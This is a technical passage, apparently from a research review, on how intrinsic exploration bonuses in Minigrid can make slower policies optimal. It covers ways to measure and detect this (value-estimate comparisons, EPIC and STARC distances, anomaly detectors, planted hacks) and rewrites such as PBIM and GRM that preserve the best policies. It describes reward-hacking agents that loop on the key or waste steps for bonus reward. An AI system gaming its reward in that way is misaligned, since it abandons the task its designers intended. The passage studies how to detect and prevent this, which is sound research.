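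Policy entropy helps identify agents that have learned almost nothing. It can't exceed 1.95 with seven actions, and Metoyer's agents with the reset had medians of 1.84 to 1.94. But high entropy doesn't always mean failure. In one setting without the reset, all 20 agents learned the level with a median entropy of 1.14, despite typically spending 8% of their steps on the useless "done" action. In another, the median was only 0.29, yet nine of the 20 agents ended up repeatedly picking up the key instead of finishing.

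An agent can also consistently avoid the task while its entropy stays high. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes agents without a bonus in a task that penalizes falls. They stopped falling, but then let episodes time out without ever reaching the goal. Their entropy didn't collapse, because they kept varying their actions within a safe region.

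### Policy divergence

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues compared each fully trained agent with the no-bonus baseline by where the two spent their time. They ran each agent for N = 5,000 steps on a layout and counted the steps it spent at each grid position. If S(i,j) is the count for the agent with a bonus and S′(i,j) the count for the baseline, then

policy divergence = (1/N) Σ |S(i,j) − S′(i,j)|,

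where the sum runs over all positions. They averaged the result over ten randomly chosen layouts. The score is 0 if both agents divide their time over the grid in the same way, and 2 if they never use the same tile. Half the score is the share of time that one agent would have to spend elsewhere to match the other, so a score of 0.40 means a mismatch of 20%.

| Level | Count | Entropy | ICM | Count, converted by GRM | Entropy, converted by GRM | ICM, converted by GRM |
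|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Empty 16×16 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| FourRooms | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The entropy agents on RedBlueDoors, which had the highest score (0.99), did have a poor policy. But agents that scored about 0.77 included some that behaved well and some that behaved badly. The entropy agents on Empty scored 0.77 and followed an almost perfect route, and the ICM agents on RedBlueDoors scored the same with the clearest route of any bonus. The ICM agents on FourRooms scored 0.76 and did worse than the baseline.

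An example on Empty shows how this can happen. The agent starts in the top left corner facing right, and the goal is in the bottom right corner. It can go right and then down, with 26 forward moves and one turn, or down and then right, which takes one more turn. The extra step changes the return by only about 0.001. But the two routes share only the starting tile and the goal, so their policy divergence is about 1.93 out of 2. A baseline that took the lower route 40% of the time would have a divergence of 0.77 from an agent that always took the upper one. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues report that their baseline sometimes took the lower route and that their entropy agents kept to the upper one, so a harmless choice of route may account for much of that 0.77.

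Policy divergence can also miss wasted steps. Suppose an agent takes the upper route but waits for two steps on every tile before the goal. It needs 79 steps instead of 27, but the share of time it spends on each tile barely changes, so its divergence from the efficient agent is only about 0.05. An episodic count bonus can make this kind of delay worthwhile.

Visit counts also omit the order of events, so an agent that visits the key and then the door can have the same totals as one that visits the door first. Heatmaps, which show these counts as colours, have the same limitation, as Villalobos-Arias and colleagues acknowledge. They also capped the highest values in their heatmaps to make them easier to read, which can hide how long an agent stood on one tile. Failed episodes can dominate both the heatmaps and the divergence scores because they last so long. For example, an agent that succeeds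 in 37 steps but fails one episode in 18 spends about half of its recorded time in failed episodes. Giving every episode equal weight would correct this.

It's also unclear how much of each score is ordinary variation between training runs, because Villalobos-Arias and colleagues don't report the divergence between two agents trained without a bonus. On DoorKey and RedBlueDoors, their baseline failed in two of its ten runs. If an agent with a bonus behaved exactly like the eight successful baseline agents but shared no tiles with the two failures, its average divergence from the baseline would be 0.4, as high as the count bonus's score on DoorKey. The failed runs probably add less than that, since failed agents visit some of the same tiles.

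Other experiments also found large differences between no-bonus agents. In Metoyer's runs on the 8×8 DoorKey, 11 of 20 no-bonus agents learned the level, so the chance that two picked at random would include one success and one failure is slightly more than half. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* reports a "seed lottery" on a Minigrid memory level, where no-bonus runs split into two groups with very different results.

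### Better references than the baseline

An agent trained with an optimality-preserving version of the same bonus is often a better reference. It still receives a signal before its first success, but the bonus doesn't make a slower policy optimal. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, Forbes and colleagues' no-bonus agent almost never finished, so it couldn't show how fast a good agent would be, but their GRM agent could. However, the guarantee covers only the best policy, which a given agent may not have learned. On RedBlueDoors, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' agents with the converted count bonus learned a near-optimal policy in seven of ten runs, while those with the plain bonus learned the level in all ten. So a difference between the two agents doesn't prove that the plain bonus did harm.

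The length of an exact shortest path does not depend on training. Metoyer computed one for each of 200 DoorKey layouts with a breadth-first search, which lists every state the agent can reach in one action, then every new state it can reach in two, and so on until it finds the goal. The state has to include the agent's direction, what it is carrying and whether the door is open, but a small board has few enough combinations to search completely. The shortest solutions took between 9 and 26 steps, with a median of 17.

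The search uses the whole board, while the agent sees at most a seven-by-seven area in front of it. The return of the shortest path is an upper bound on the extrinsic reward an agent can earn on a layout, but an agent with a partial view may be unable to reach it. On FourRooms, the goal may be in a room the agent hasn't entered, and even an agent that explores as well as possible will sometimes try the wrong room first, so extra steps are not necessarily a fault. On Empty, the start and goal never move, so an agent can learn the 27-step route, and its partial view doesn't explain extra steps.

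On DoorKey, the partial view seems to make little difference. Metoyer's successful agents, trained with the artificial needs but no reset, took about 20 steps in the episodes they solved. Even Forbes and colleagues' best agents were slower, at about 36 steps. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' maximum return of around 0.95 on this level also corresponds to about 36 steps, while 20 steps would earn 0.972. Differences in the experiments' networks and settings may explain the gap. Comparing agents only with the baseline or the GRM agent would not have shown how much faster an agent can be.

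### A proposed procedure

The procedure proposed below combines measurements from these experiments and adds a test of whether wasted steps raise the summed reward. The full procedure has not yet been tested.

1. Set aside 200 layouts that the agents won't train on, and compute the shortest path for each. A level with a fixed layout needs only one.
2. Train at least ten agents with the bonus, ten without it and ten with an optimality-preserving version. Save copies throughout training, and train some of the agents for twice as long as planned.
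3. Run each saved agent on all the layouts, choosing actions at random from its policy as in training. At every step, record its position, direction and action, what it is carrying, the state of the doors, and both rewards.
4. Report the success rate, the extra steps in successful episodes compared with the shortest path, and the time taken to reach the key, the door and the goal. Also report the share of actions that changed nothing and the number of returns to a tile, alongside the same figures for a random agent. If policy divergence is used, report it between pairs of no-bonus agents too.
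5. Replay each shortest path with the bonus switched on, and add up the discounted rewards. Then insert a useless action at each point in turn, or a short detour, and calculate the sum again. For a lifelong bonus, use the visit counts or networks saved with the agent, and leave them fixed during the replay.

The runs in step 3 take far fewer steps than training, which takes millions. An agent that finishes in 37 steps needs about 7,400 steps for all 200 layouts, and one that always fails needs 128,000. Episode lengths for Forbes and colleagues' better agents had a standard deviation of about 13 steps. If each agent's lengths vary by a similar amount from layout to layout, the average over 200 layouts has a standard error of about one step. Training ten agents of each kind takes far more compute, but without them we couldn't tell the effect of the bonus from luck in a single run.

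Step 5 tests directly whether the optimum has changed. If inserting an action raises the summed reward, going straight to the goal is no longer best on that layout. For example, a good agent with Forbes and colleagues' count bonus might be on the tile next to the goal for the first time. Under Minigrid's reward formula, one useless action there raises the discounted sum by about 0.004 at α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, but lowers it by about 0.008 at α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99.

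A changed optimum explains an agent's delay only if the agent wastes steps where the replay shows that waiting increases total reward. The delay should also persist or grow with longer training, and disappear in agents trained with the optimality-preserving bonus. If no insertion or detour increases total reward and the extra steps decrease with training, unfinished learning is the better explanation. Both causes can affect the same agent. For example, the bonus may reward a two-step wait near the goal while the agent loses most of its time looking for the key.

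The replay can also show that apparent reward hacking is a failure of learning. In one of Metoyer's settings without the reset, nine agents repeatedly tried to pick up and drop the key instead of finishing the level, as if they had given up the task for the bonus. Their discounted summed reward averaged −0.94, because the other two needs kept growing. On each of the 200 layouts, at least one path to the goal earned 0.97 or more, so the agents were doing badly even by the reward they were trained on.

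Metoyer's agents with the reset failed for the same reason. The bonus rewarded reductions in need, so an episode that didn't reach the goal could earn at most 0.75, the level of need at the start, and the agents earned about 0.7. A path to the goal with one or two resets earned at least 1.46 on every layout. The optimum changed slightly, because a reset takes a step and does nothing for the task, but this can't explain why the agents failed to finish.

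For other bonuses, the replay is less conclusive. If an agent earns more summed reward than the shortest path on the same layout, the shortest path isn't optimal for that reward. It may also not be optimal when the agent earns less, because the agent may not have learned to exploit the bonus. Testing one insertion at a time can also miss a longer detour that increases the summed reward only when taken in full, such as a walk through several unvisited tiles.

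The average episode lengths that Forbes and colleagues report don't show why their agent with the plain bonus took 23 extra steps. It may have waited on newly visited tiles, where the bonus made waiting worthwhile, or searched inefficiently for the key.

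## Can the misalignment be detected from the agent's value estimates or from the rewards?

We can see from a log of an agent's steps that it wastes time, but we may not see why. If the agent estimates its extrinsic and intrinsic returns separately, we can check in each state whether the intrinsic bonus makes an action that is worse for the task look better. We can also change the bonus during training or compare the two reward functions directly.

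### Comparing the value estimates

The agents in Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' experiments have two critics, which are networks that estimate value. One predicts the extrinsic return and the other the intrinsic return. Suppose they give these values for two actions in the same state, with the bonus coefficient β already included:

| Action | Extrinsic value | Intrinsic value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
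| Move forward | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Toggle | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Moving forward is better for the task by 0.01, but toggling is better by 0.02 once the bonus is included. If the estimates are right, the bonus has reversed the ranking and violates the no-harm condition. Intrinsic value scales with β, so moving forward would again have the higher value if β were less than a third of its present value.

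PPO's critics estimate the value of a state, not of each action in it. In Minigrid, one can easily compute the action values from these estimates because the rules are deterministic by default. One can save the state, try each of the seven actions, and add the reward received to γ times the critic's estimate for the next state. Doing this once for each kind of reward fills in the table.

Forbes and colleagues make a similar comparison in ADOPS, their method for correcting a bonus during training. ADOPS compares the action the agent has just taken with the average for its current policy. If the action is worse than average for the task but no worse than average once the bonus counts, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is below average on both. It raises the bonus in the opposite case. To detect misalignment with this comparison, one would leave the bonus unchanged and record how often,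 and by how much, ADOPS would have changed it.

If the agent in the example takes both actions equally often, its average value is 0.895 for the task and 0.910 for the sum. Toggling is below the task average and above the sum average, so the alarm goes off. Once the agent always toggles, the average equals the value of toggling, so the alarm stops even though the agent always takes the worse action for the task. Comparing all seven actions avoids this problem, since moving forward still has a higher extrinsic value and a lower sum than toggling.

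Forbes and colleagues tested the comparison only as a correction, with an RND bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. Using it to detect misalignment in a gridworld is still a proposal. The agents that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues saved would be good ones to try it on.

The value estimates would have to be accurate, because a wasted step next to the goal lowers the discounted return by only about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. An error of that size in either critic can hide a reversal or produce a false one. The intrinsic critic's estimates also tend to be too high while a bonus is fading, because it learns from bonuses the agent has already received.

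Action values can also be estimated without the critics, by letting the saved agent play on many times after each action and averaging each of the two returns. If discounted returns have a standard deviation of about 0.05 between episodes, measuring a 0.01 difference between two actions with a standard error of a third of that difference takes about 450 episodes per action. This is practical for a few chosen states, such as the tiles next to the key, the door and the goal.

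Either way, the values are for the agent's current policy, whereas the no-harm condition concerns the best policies. Early in training, a trip to an unseen room may appear to lower the expected task reward, but the agent has to make such trips to explore. An alarm is more worrying if it continues after the agent has learned to reach the goal reliably.

### Before the first success

Until the agent has reached the goal, its extrinsic critic has learned nothing about the task. It may value moving forward at 0.0002 and toggling at 0.0001, but only because of the network's random starting weights. Almost any bonus can reverse this difference, so a check that flags such reversals would constantly raise false alarms.

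Ignoring very small differences would stop the false alarms, but then the alarm also wouldn't go off for an agent that watches a noisy TV and never looks for the goal. Comparing values is therefore useless in the cases where the bonus does the most harm. Forbes and colleagues note that critics' estimates are much better later in training, and one version of their ADOPS method phases in the correction gradually. An alarm could likewise wait until the extrinsic critic's predictions match the returns in test episodes. Until then, the success rate is a better warning.

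The estimates can remain wrong in places after the first success. On RedBlueDoors, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues' entropy agents opened the red door and then ignored the blue one. If an agent has hardly ever opened the blue door at the right time, its extrinsic critic may give that action a low value too. The two rankings would then agree, and the alarm would not go off even though the agent is failing. The absence of an alarm would still suggest that the current bonus isn't what keeps the agent from the blue door.

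### Switching the bonus off

A more direct test is to set β to zero and continue training. If the episodes get shorter, the bonus may have caused the extra steps. But they might have got shorter anyway, so the test needs a control. One would train several copies of the same saved agent with β = 0 and several with β unchanged, for the same number of steps.

| Copies with β unchanged | Copies with β = 0 | Likely explanation |
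|---|---|---|
| Episodes stay long | Episodes get shorter | The bonus was sustaining the extra steps |
| Episodes get shorter | Episodes get shorter at the same rate | Learning was unfinished, and the bonus made little difference |
| Episodes stay long | Episodes stay long | The agent is stuck for another reason, or the bonus did its harm earlier |
| Episodes stay the same | Episodes get longer, or the agent stops finishing | The agent still depended on the bonus |

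The result in the first row is consistent with the bonus having changed which policy is optimal, but doesn't prove it. A bonus can also slow learning without changing the optimal policy, and removing it would then speed the agent up too. Replaying a shortest path with useless actions inserted can help distinguish the two explanations.

The fourth result doesn't show that the bonus and the task agree. In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues tested PIES, a method that steadily lowers the bonus, in their case to zero halfway through training. Returns were good at first, fell quickly as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Agents in that game need the bonus to obtain any extrinsic reward consistently. An agent on the 16×16 DoorKey might fail for the same reason once its bonus is removed, even if the bonus had been encouraging detours.

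The intrinsic critic has to be switched off along with the bonus, or the agent may keep heading for places where the critic still predicts a bonus. If a single critic estimates the summed return, its predictions will be too high until it adjusts, so the first updates after the bonus is switched off are poor evidence about misalignment.

### Varying the coefficient

Training new agents at several values of β can provide stronger evidence than a single switch, if there is a prediction to compare them with. One such prediction is that an agent with the episodic count bonus will wait next to the goal when α/(n + 1) > 1 − γ. At γ = 0.995, an agent that has just reached that tile for the first time gains by waiting one step if α exceeds 0.01, two steps if it exceeds 0.015, and three if it exceeds 0.02. At γ = 0.99, these thresholds double.

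If agents trained at γ = 0.995 with α at 0.0075, 0.0125, 0.0175 and 0.0225 wasted zero, one, two and three steps there, respectively, that pattern would be hard to explain as unfinished learning. But the agent gains only about a thousandth of the success reward from the last of these wasted steps, so training may not reproduce the pattern exactly. The absence of a clear pattern would therefore not rule out a changed optimum.

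Before the first success, changing the bonus weight β may have no effect if the code normalizes PPO's advantage estimates, because multiplying the bonus by ten leaves the normalized values unchanged.

Researchers vary β mainly to find a good setting. For the count bonus on FourRooms, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues chose β = 1 for the plain version and β = 0.05 for the version converted by GRM, so the difference between those agents isn't due to the conversion alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues halved the coefficient in one version of ADOPS, and the agents learned faster than in their other runs. This suggests the usual coefficient was too high, but not that it changed the best policy. Neither the controlled switch nor the comparison with predicted thresholds has been tried in Minigrid.

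### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparing the extrinsic reward with the summed reward may also be possible without training an agent. Rewards that look very different can favour the same policies, so subtracting one from the other isn't enough. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to deal with this.

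EPIC first removes potential shaping, which is any added reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ gives each state a score. Along an endless path these terms cancel except for the starting score, so they can't change which policy is best. EPIC replaces each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same C(R). The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions. It runs from 0, for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, to 1, for exact opposites.

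Gleave and colleagues measured the distance between rewards they had written by hand for a 3×3 gridworld. A sparse reward and a dense one had a distance of 0, although they looked quite different. Another pair had a distance of 0.27, although both rewards led to the same best policy unless the agent could slip. In Minigrid, where moves normally succeed, such a distance would wrongly suggest misalignment.

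A constant bonus causes the opposite error. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists constant shifts among the changes that EPIC ignores because they preserve the best policy. Constant shifts do preserve it in a task that never ends, but in Minigrid a large enough constant bonus makes it best never to finish. If the sample contains only transitions from running episodes, the EPIC distance is still exactly 0. Detecting the conflict requires adding a "finished" state that gives zero reward forever and including it in the sample.

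The choice of transitions matters for other bonuses too. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that matched the true reward except near one rarely visited place, where it gave more reward than the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random agent and 0.00005 on an expert's, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. A count bonus is similar because it is largest in states the agent has seldom visited. On a small Minigrid board, one can avoid the problem by listing every state.

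EPIC also evaluates jumps between unrelated states, since it draws S and S′ independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward can be inaccurate on transitions unlike those it was trained on. An ICM bonus has this weakness because its forward model was never trained on an agent jumping across the room, so the prediction error for such a jump is a poor guide to the bonus in real play. The paper's alternative distance, DARD, uses transitions that follow from the level's rules.

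Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent following the best policy for the other reward loses at most 16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance between the two rewards in extrinsic return. Here ‖R‖₂ is the root mean square of the extrinsic reward over the sample, and K must be large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than K times as likely under either reward's best policy as it is in the sample.

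In the 16×16 Empty room, a sample that weights all 5,460 state-action pairs equally makes K at least 5,460, because a deterministic agent's first move is certain. With γ = 0.99 and a success reward of 1, the distance would then have to be below about 0.000006 to rule out losing the whole reward.

### A distance that uses the level's rules

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that suits Minigrid better because it takes the environment's rules into account. One version replaces the reward for each action with the expected value of

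reward + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the value of a state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This is how much better the action is than that policy's average. The next step divides each converted reward by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter, and then measures how far apart the two are. The calculation resembles the check on two critics, but it covers the whole level and gives one number.

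A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower limits on the worst loss from preferring one policy to another under the wrong reward. Ranking all policies the same way is a stricter requirement than an exploration bonus needs to meet, so a positive distance alone can't show that the bonus has changed the best policy. For example, the DoorKey bonus with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99 has a positive distance because it reverses the order of some bad policies, but it never makes waiting near the goal worthwhile.

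Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial worlds with 32 states and four actions. The loss from optimizing the wrong reward had a correlation of 0.856 with the version of the STARC distance above and 0.778 with the EPIC distance.

They also estimated STARC distances from samples in a simulated robot-arm task. The estimate was about 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for two opposite ones. The estimates put the five rewards they compared in the right order, but the individual values would be misleading as alarm thresholds. In a small gridworld, one can calculate the distance exactly.

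These experiments used hand-written, random or learned task rewards without an exploration bonus. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses EPIC with intrinsic rewards for skills, but as an objective to optimize. Measuring the conflict between a Minigrid task and its exploration bonus with EPIC or STARC is still a proposal.

### Freezing a bonus that changes

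EPIC and STARC require a reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. As Lidayan and colleagues point out, an intrinsic reward can depend on everything the agent has experienced, so the summed reward usually doesn't meet this requirement. Measuring a distance therefore requires freezing the visit counts or networks first, as in the replay of shortest paths.

The frozen bonus can differ a lot from the one the agent faces. Suppose the agent has visited a state once. With β = 1, the bonus for a second visit is 1/√2, or about 0.71. At γ = 0.99, the discounted bonus from staying there forever is about 71 if the count is frozen, but about 16 if the count keeps rising. Freezing the bonus at several points in training can show whether the conflict is fading, but one frozen bonus doesn't describe the whole run.

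An episodic count also depends on where the agent has been in the current episode, so freezing the training history isn't enough. The state could include a list of visited tiles, but the 196 tiles of the Empty room have about 10⁵⁹ combinations of visited and unvisited, which makes it impossible to calculate an exact distance. An estimate from recorded episodes would be noisy.

Freezing an entropy bonus removes part of what makes it harmful. If we fix the bonus in each state at the current policy's entropy, an agent can still gain by going to states with high entropy, but it can no longer gain by acting more randomly, as it could if the bonus changed with the policy.

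### Comparing where policies spend their time

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, some reasonable behaviour that the designer has in mind. They use its occupancy measure,

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[Σ γ^t × 1(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)],

where 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each combination of state and action. A stand-in reward, or proxy, counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the base policy's states and actions. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing that proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns.

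For an exploration bonus, the extrinsic reward is the true reward, and the sum of the extrinsic reward and the bonus is the proxy. In a sparse-reward level, the correlation between the two is a poor sign of misalignment. If an agent reaches the goal every 37 steps and receives 1 each time, the correlation under Forbes and colleagues' episodic bonus at α = 0.02 is at least about 0.998 when all steps count equally, because the rare success reward is much larger than the bonus. Yet at γ = 0.995, the agent they trained with that bonus wasted more than a third of its steps.

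Whether this agent counts as reward hacking also depends on the base policy. It does if the base is the agent with the converted bonus, which earned a higher discounted return, but not if the base is the no-bonus agent from the same experiment, which almost never finished. In a hard level where the base policy never reaches the goal, the correlation is undefined and no agent can earn less than the base.

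Occupancy measures can reveal some wasted steps that position counts miss. Policy divergence is small for an agent that waits two steps on every tile, even though two-thirds of its actions are useless. Laidlaw and colleagues favour χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative difference between two occupancy measures. If the base agent uses useless actions 1% of the time and otherwise moves through the same states, the χ² divergence is about 44. But like policy divergence, it can be large when an agent takes a different route of the same length.

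Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in an illustrative gridworld and four more realistic tasks, including traffic control and blood-glucose regulation. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy brought the true reward below the base policy's level. The gridworld test did not include an exploration bonus.

### Anomaly detectors and planted temptations

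Some of the realistic tasks come from a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who also proposed detecting misspecified rewards from the resulting policies. They set an anomaly-detection task, in which a program must pick out aberrant policies, and offered several simple baseline detectors. In Minigrid, one could treat agents with an optimality-preserving bonus as normal and look for agents whose actions differ from theirs.

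Such a detector may miss behaviour that appears only later in training. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that more capable agents often exploited a faulty reward more, and that some changed their behaviour abruptly past a capability threshold. A Minigrid agent may likewise learn to reach the goal long before it learns that waiting increases its reward, so it makes sense to run the detector throughout training.

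Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built automatic detectors for six kinds of reward hacking and analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and environments of their own. They report that false positives and changes in behaviour over time make their countermeasures harder to use in practice. An exploring agent's behaviour changes throughout training, so both problems are likely in Minigrid too.

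To measure how often a detector is wrong, researchers need cases where they already know whether the agent is misaligned. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes how to plant known hacks in an environment so that a program can determine with certainty whether an agent has used them. Its experiments tested language models in text games. In Minigrid, a ball that the agent can change to a random colour could serve the same purpose, since a program can count every step the agent spends changing it.

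Forbes and colleagues' count bonus could provide test cases for the value comparison. When the agent first reaches the tile next to the goal, the comparison should flag misalignment at α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, where waiting gives a higher return than entering the goal, but not at α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, where it doesn't.

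## Can an intrinsic reward be rewritten so that it cannot change the best policy?

Several ways of rewriting a bonus provably keep the task's best policies the best. Most of them give the agent the bonus and later subtract it, so that it adds the same amount to the return whatever the agent does. The proofs don't cover how well an agent learns, however. In practice, some agents with rewritten bonuses learned more slowly than agents without any bonus, and a few never learned at all.

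### Rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell gave the basic result in 1999. Give every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Over N steps, the discounted sum of these payments is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so the route between them doesn't affect the total. In a task that never ends, γ^N shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't choose where it starts, so this potential-based shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

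Suppose that in DoorKey Φ is 0.5 while the agent carries the key and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, picking up the key adds 0.495 to the agent's reward. Dropping it on the next step subtracts 0.5, which is 0.495 after discounting, so an agent that keeps picking up and dropping the key gains nothing. A plain bonus of 0.495 for each pick-up would reward it every time. Forbes and colleagues mention a well-known failure of such a bonus, in which a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal learned to ride in small circles.

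If shaping doesn't change the order of the policies, it can help only by changing how the agent learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a result by Wiewiora for Q-learning with a table of values. An agent with potential-based shaping behaves exactly like an agent without it whose table starts at Φ(s) instead of zero, as long as both choose actions by comparing values within a state. The potential acts as a first guess that experience can later correct. The equivalence doesn't automatically hold for neural networks.

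### Episodes that end

Minigrid's episodes end, so the term γ^N Φ(s_N) doesn't vanish, and the agent influences when and where the episode ends. If the potential is −2 everywhere, including at the goal, and γ = 0.99, the agent receives a bonus of −1.98 + 2 = 0.02 at every step. This constant bonus exceeds 0.0101, the threshold above which the agent's best policy is never to finish.

Grześ solved this problem in 2017 by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, wherever and whenever it ends. In the example, the step into the goal now gives a bonus of 0 + 2 = 2, exactly what the agent would have received by collecting 0.02 forever. Finishing therefore no longer reduces the agent's total bonus.

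### Bonuses that depend on history

The 1999 theorem requires a fixed potential that depends only on the state. A count bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to a state, and ICM and RND bonuses change as their networks train, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time. Each step must then use the old state's potential when the agent leaves it and the new state's potential when the agent arrives.

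In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to automatically convert any ordinary reward function into a potential-based one. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this conversion preserves the best choice only for the first action of an episode, so later actions may still be wrong for the task.

Forbes and colleagues found a more general condition. Let Φ_t be the potential at step t, which may now depend on anything, including the whole of training. The best policies stay the same if, at every step t, the expected value of

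γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t

doesn't depend on the action the agent takes at that step. Earlier methods made each of the two terms independent of the action. Here both may depend on it, provided that the dependence cancels when they are combined.

### Taking the bonus back at the end

Forbes and colleagues' first conversion, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), works because any series of bonuses already has almost the required form, γΦ_(t+1) − Φ_t. Let F_t be the bonus at step t and U_t the discounted sum of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then F_t = U_t − γU_(t+1), which has this form with Φ_t = −U_t. The agent receives only F_t, so U_t does not have to be known in advance, and only the last bonus has to change.

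PBIM pays every bonus as usual until the last step, and then pays

−[F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ].

The divisions make up for discounting. Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 0.9, and the first two bonuses are 1 and 0.5. The last bonus is then −(1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9), or about −1.79. The discounted sum of the bonuses is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.81 × 1.79 = 0.

The deduction that offsets an early bonus becomes large in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of an 8×8 DoorKey episode leads to a deduction of 1/0.99^639, or about 615, if the episode runs to step 640. In a seven-room MultiRoom level with a limit of 140 steps, the deduction for the same bonus is at most about 4.

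Forbes and colleagues saw another problem with PBIM. Exploration bonuses are nearly always positive, so the agent receives a small reward on most steps and a large penalty on the last one. It may learn to treat the states where episodes end as bad, and in DoorKey one of them is the goal. They added a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus F̄ from each bonus before giving it to the agent. The bonuses and the final penalty are then both about zero on average. Subtracting F̄ doesn't affect the proof, because F̄ doesn't depend on the agent's current action.

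The proof assumes that a bonus never depends on actions the agent takes later. When the agent chooses an action at step t, PBIM has yet to subtract the bonuses the agent has already earned, but the agent can no longer change them. If a later action could change an earlier bonus, it would also change the amount subtracted, and the subtraction would influence the agent's choice. Count, ICM and RND bonuses satisfy the assumption, but most "empowerment" bonuses, which measure how much control the agent will have over future states, don't.

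### Choosing when to take it back

Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) allows the agent to pay a bonus back earlier. Its matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the agent pays back at step t. The payment at step t is

F_t − Σ γ^(i−t) F_i m(t, i),

where the sum runs over all steps i up to and including t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the agent can't pay back a bonus before it has received it. Forbes and colleagues prove that every function meeting these conditions preserves the best policies. They also prove that GRM can reproduce every potential-based reward that preserves them.

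In the GRM experiments, each bonus is subtracted from the agent's reward D steps later, or on the last step if that comes first. The amount subtracted is the bonus divided by γ once for each step of delay. With D = 0, every bonus is cancelled immediately. If D is at least as long as the episode, GRM becomes PBIM. With D = 1, the intrinsic reward on most steps is F_t − F_(t−1)/γ, roughly the difference between this bonus and the previous one, so the agent gains reward when it moves from a familiar area to an unfamiliar one and loses reward when it moves back. With a delay of ten steps and γ = 0.99, the amount subtracted is only about 11% larger than the original bonus.

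With PBIM or GRM, the discounted intrinsic rewards in every episode add up to zero, so every policy has the same return from the start of an episode as it would without the bonus. This is stronger than the no-harm condition, which concerns only the best policies. Adding the bonus never reverses the order of two policies, so the summed reward isn't hackable relative to the extrinsic reward under Skalse and colleagues' definition.

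### How a bonus that cancels can still help

If the bonus adds nothing to any policy's return, an agent that estimated all its returns correctly would ignore it. A converted bonus therefore encourages exploration only because the agent's estimates are still wrong. The agent receives the bonus as soon as it enters a new tile, but takes time to learn about the later penalty that cancels it. For example, if PPO updates its policy every 128 steps, a failed PBIM episode of 640 steps provides four batches of bonuses before the batch that contains the penalty.

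Forbes and colleagues describe this in terms of a "reward horizon", the time between an action and the rewards that depend on it. Reward designers usually try to shorten it, but PBIM lengthens it so that the agent doesn't find out too soon that the bonus is worthless. The bonus stops helping if the agent finds out before it has learned the level, but an agent that finds out much later may keep collecting bonuses after it has learned to reach the goal.

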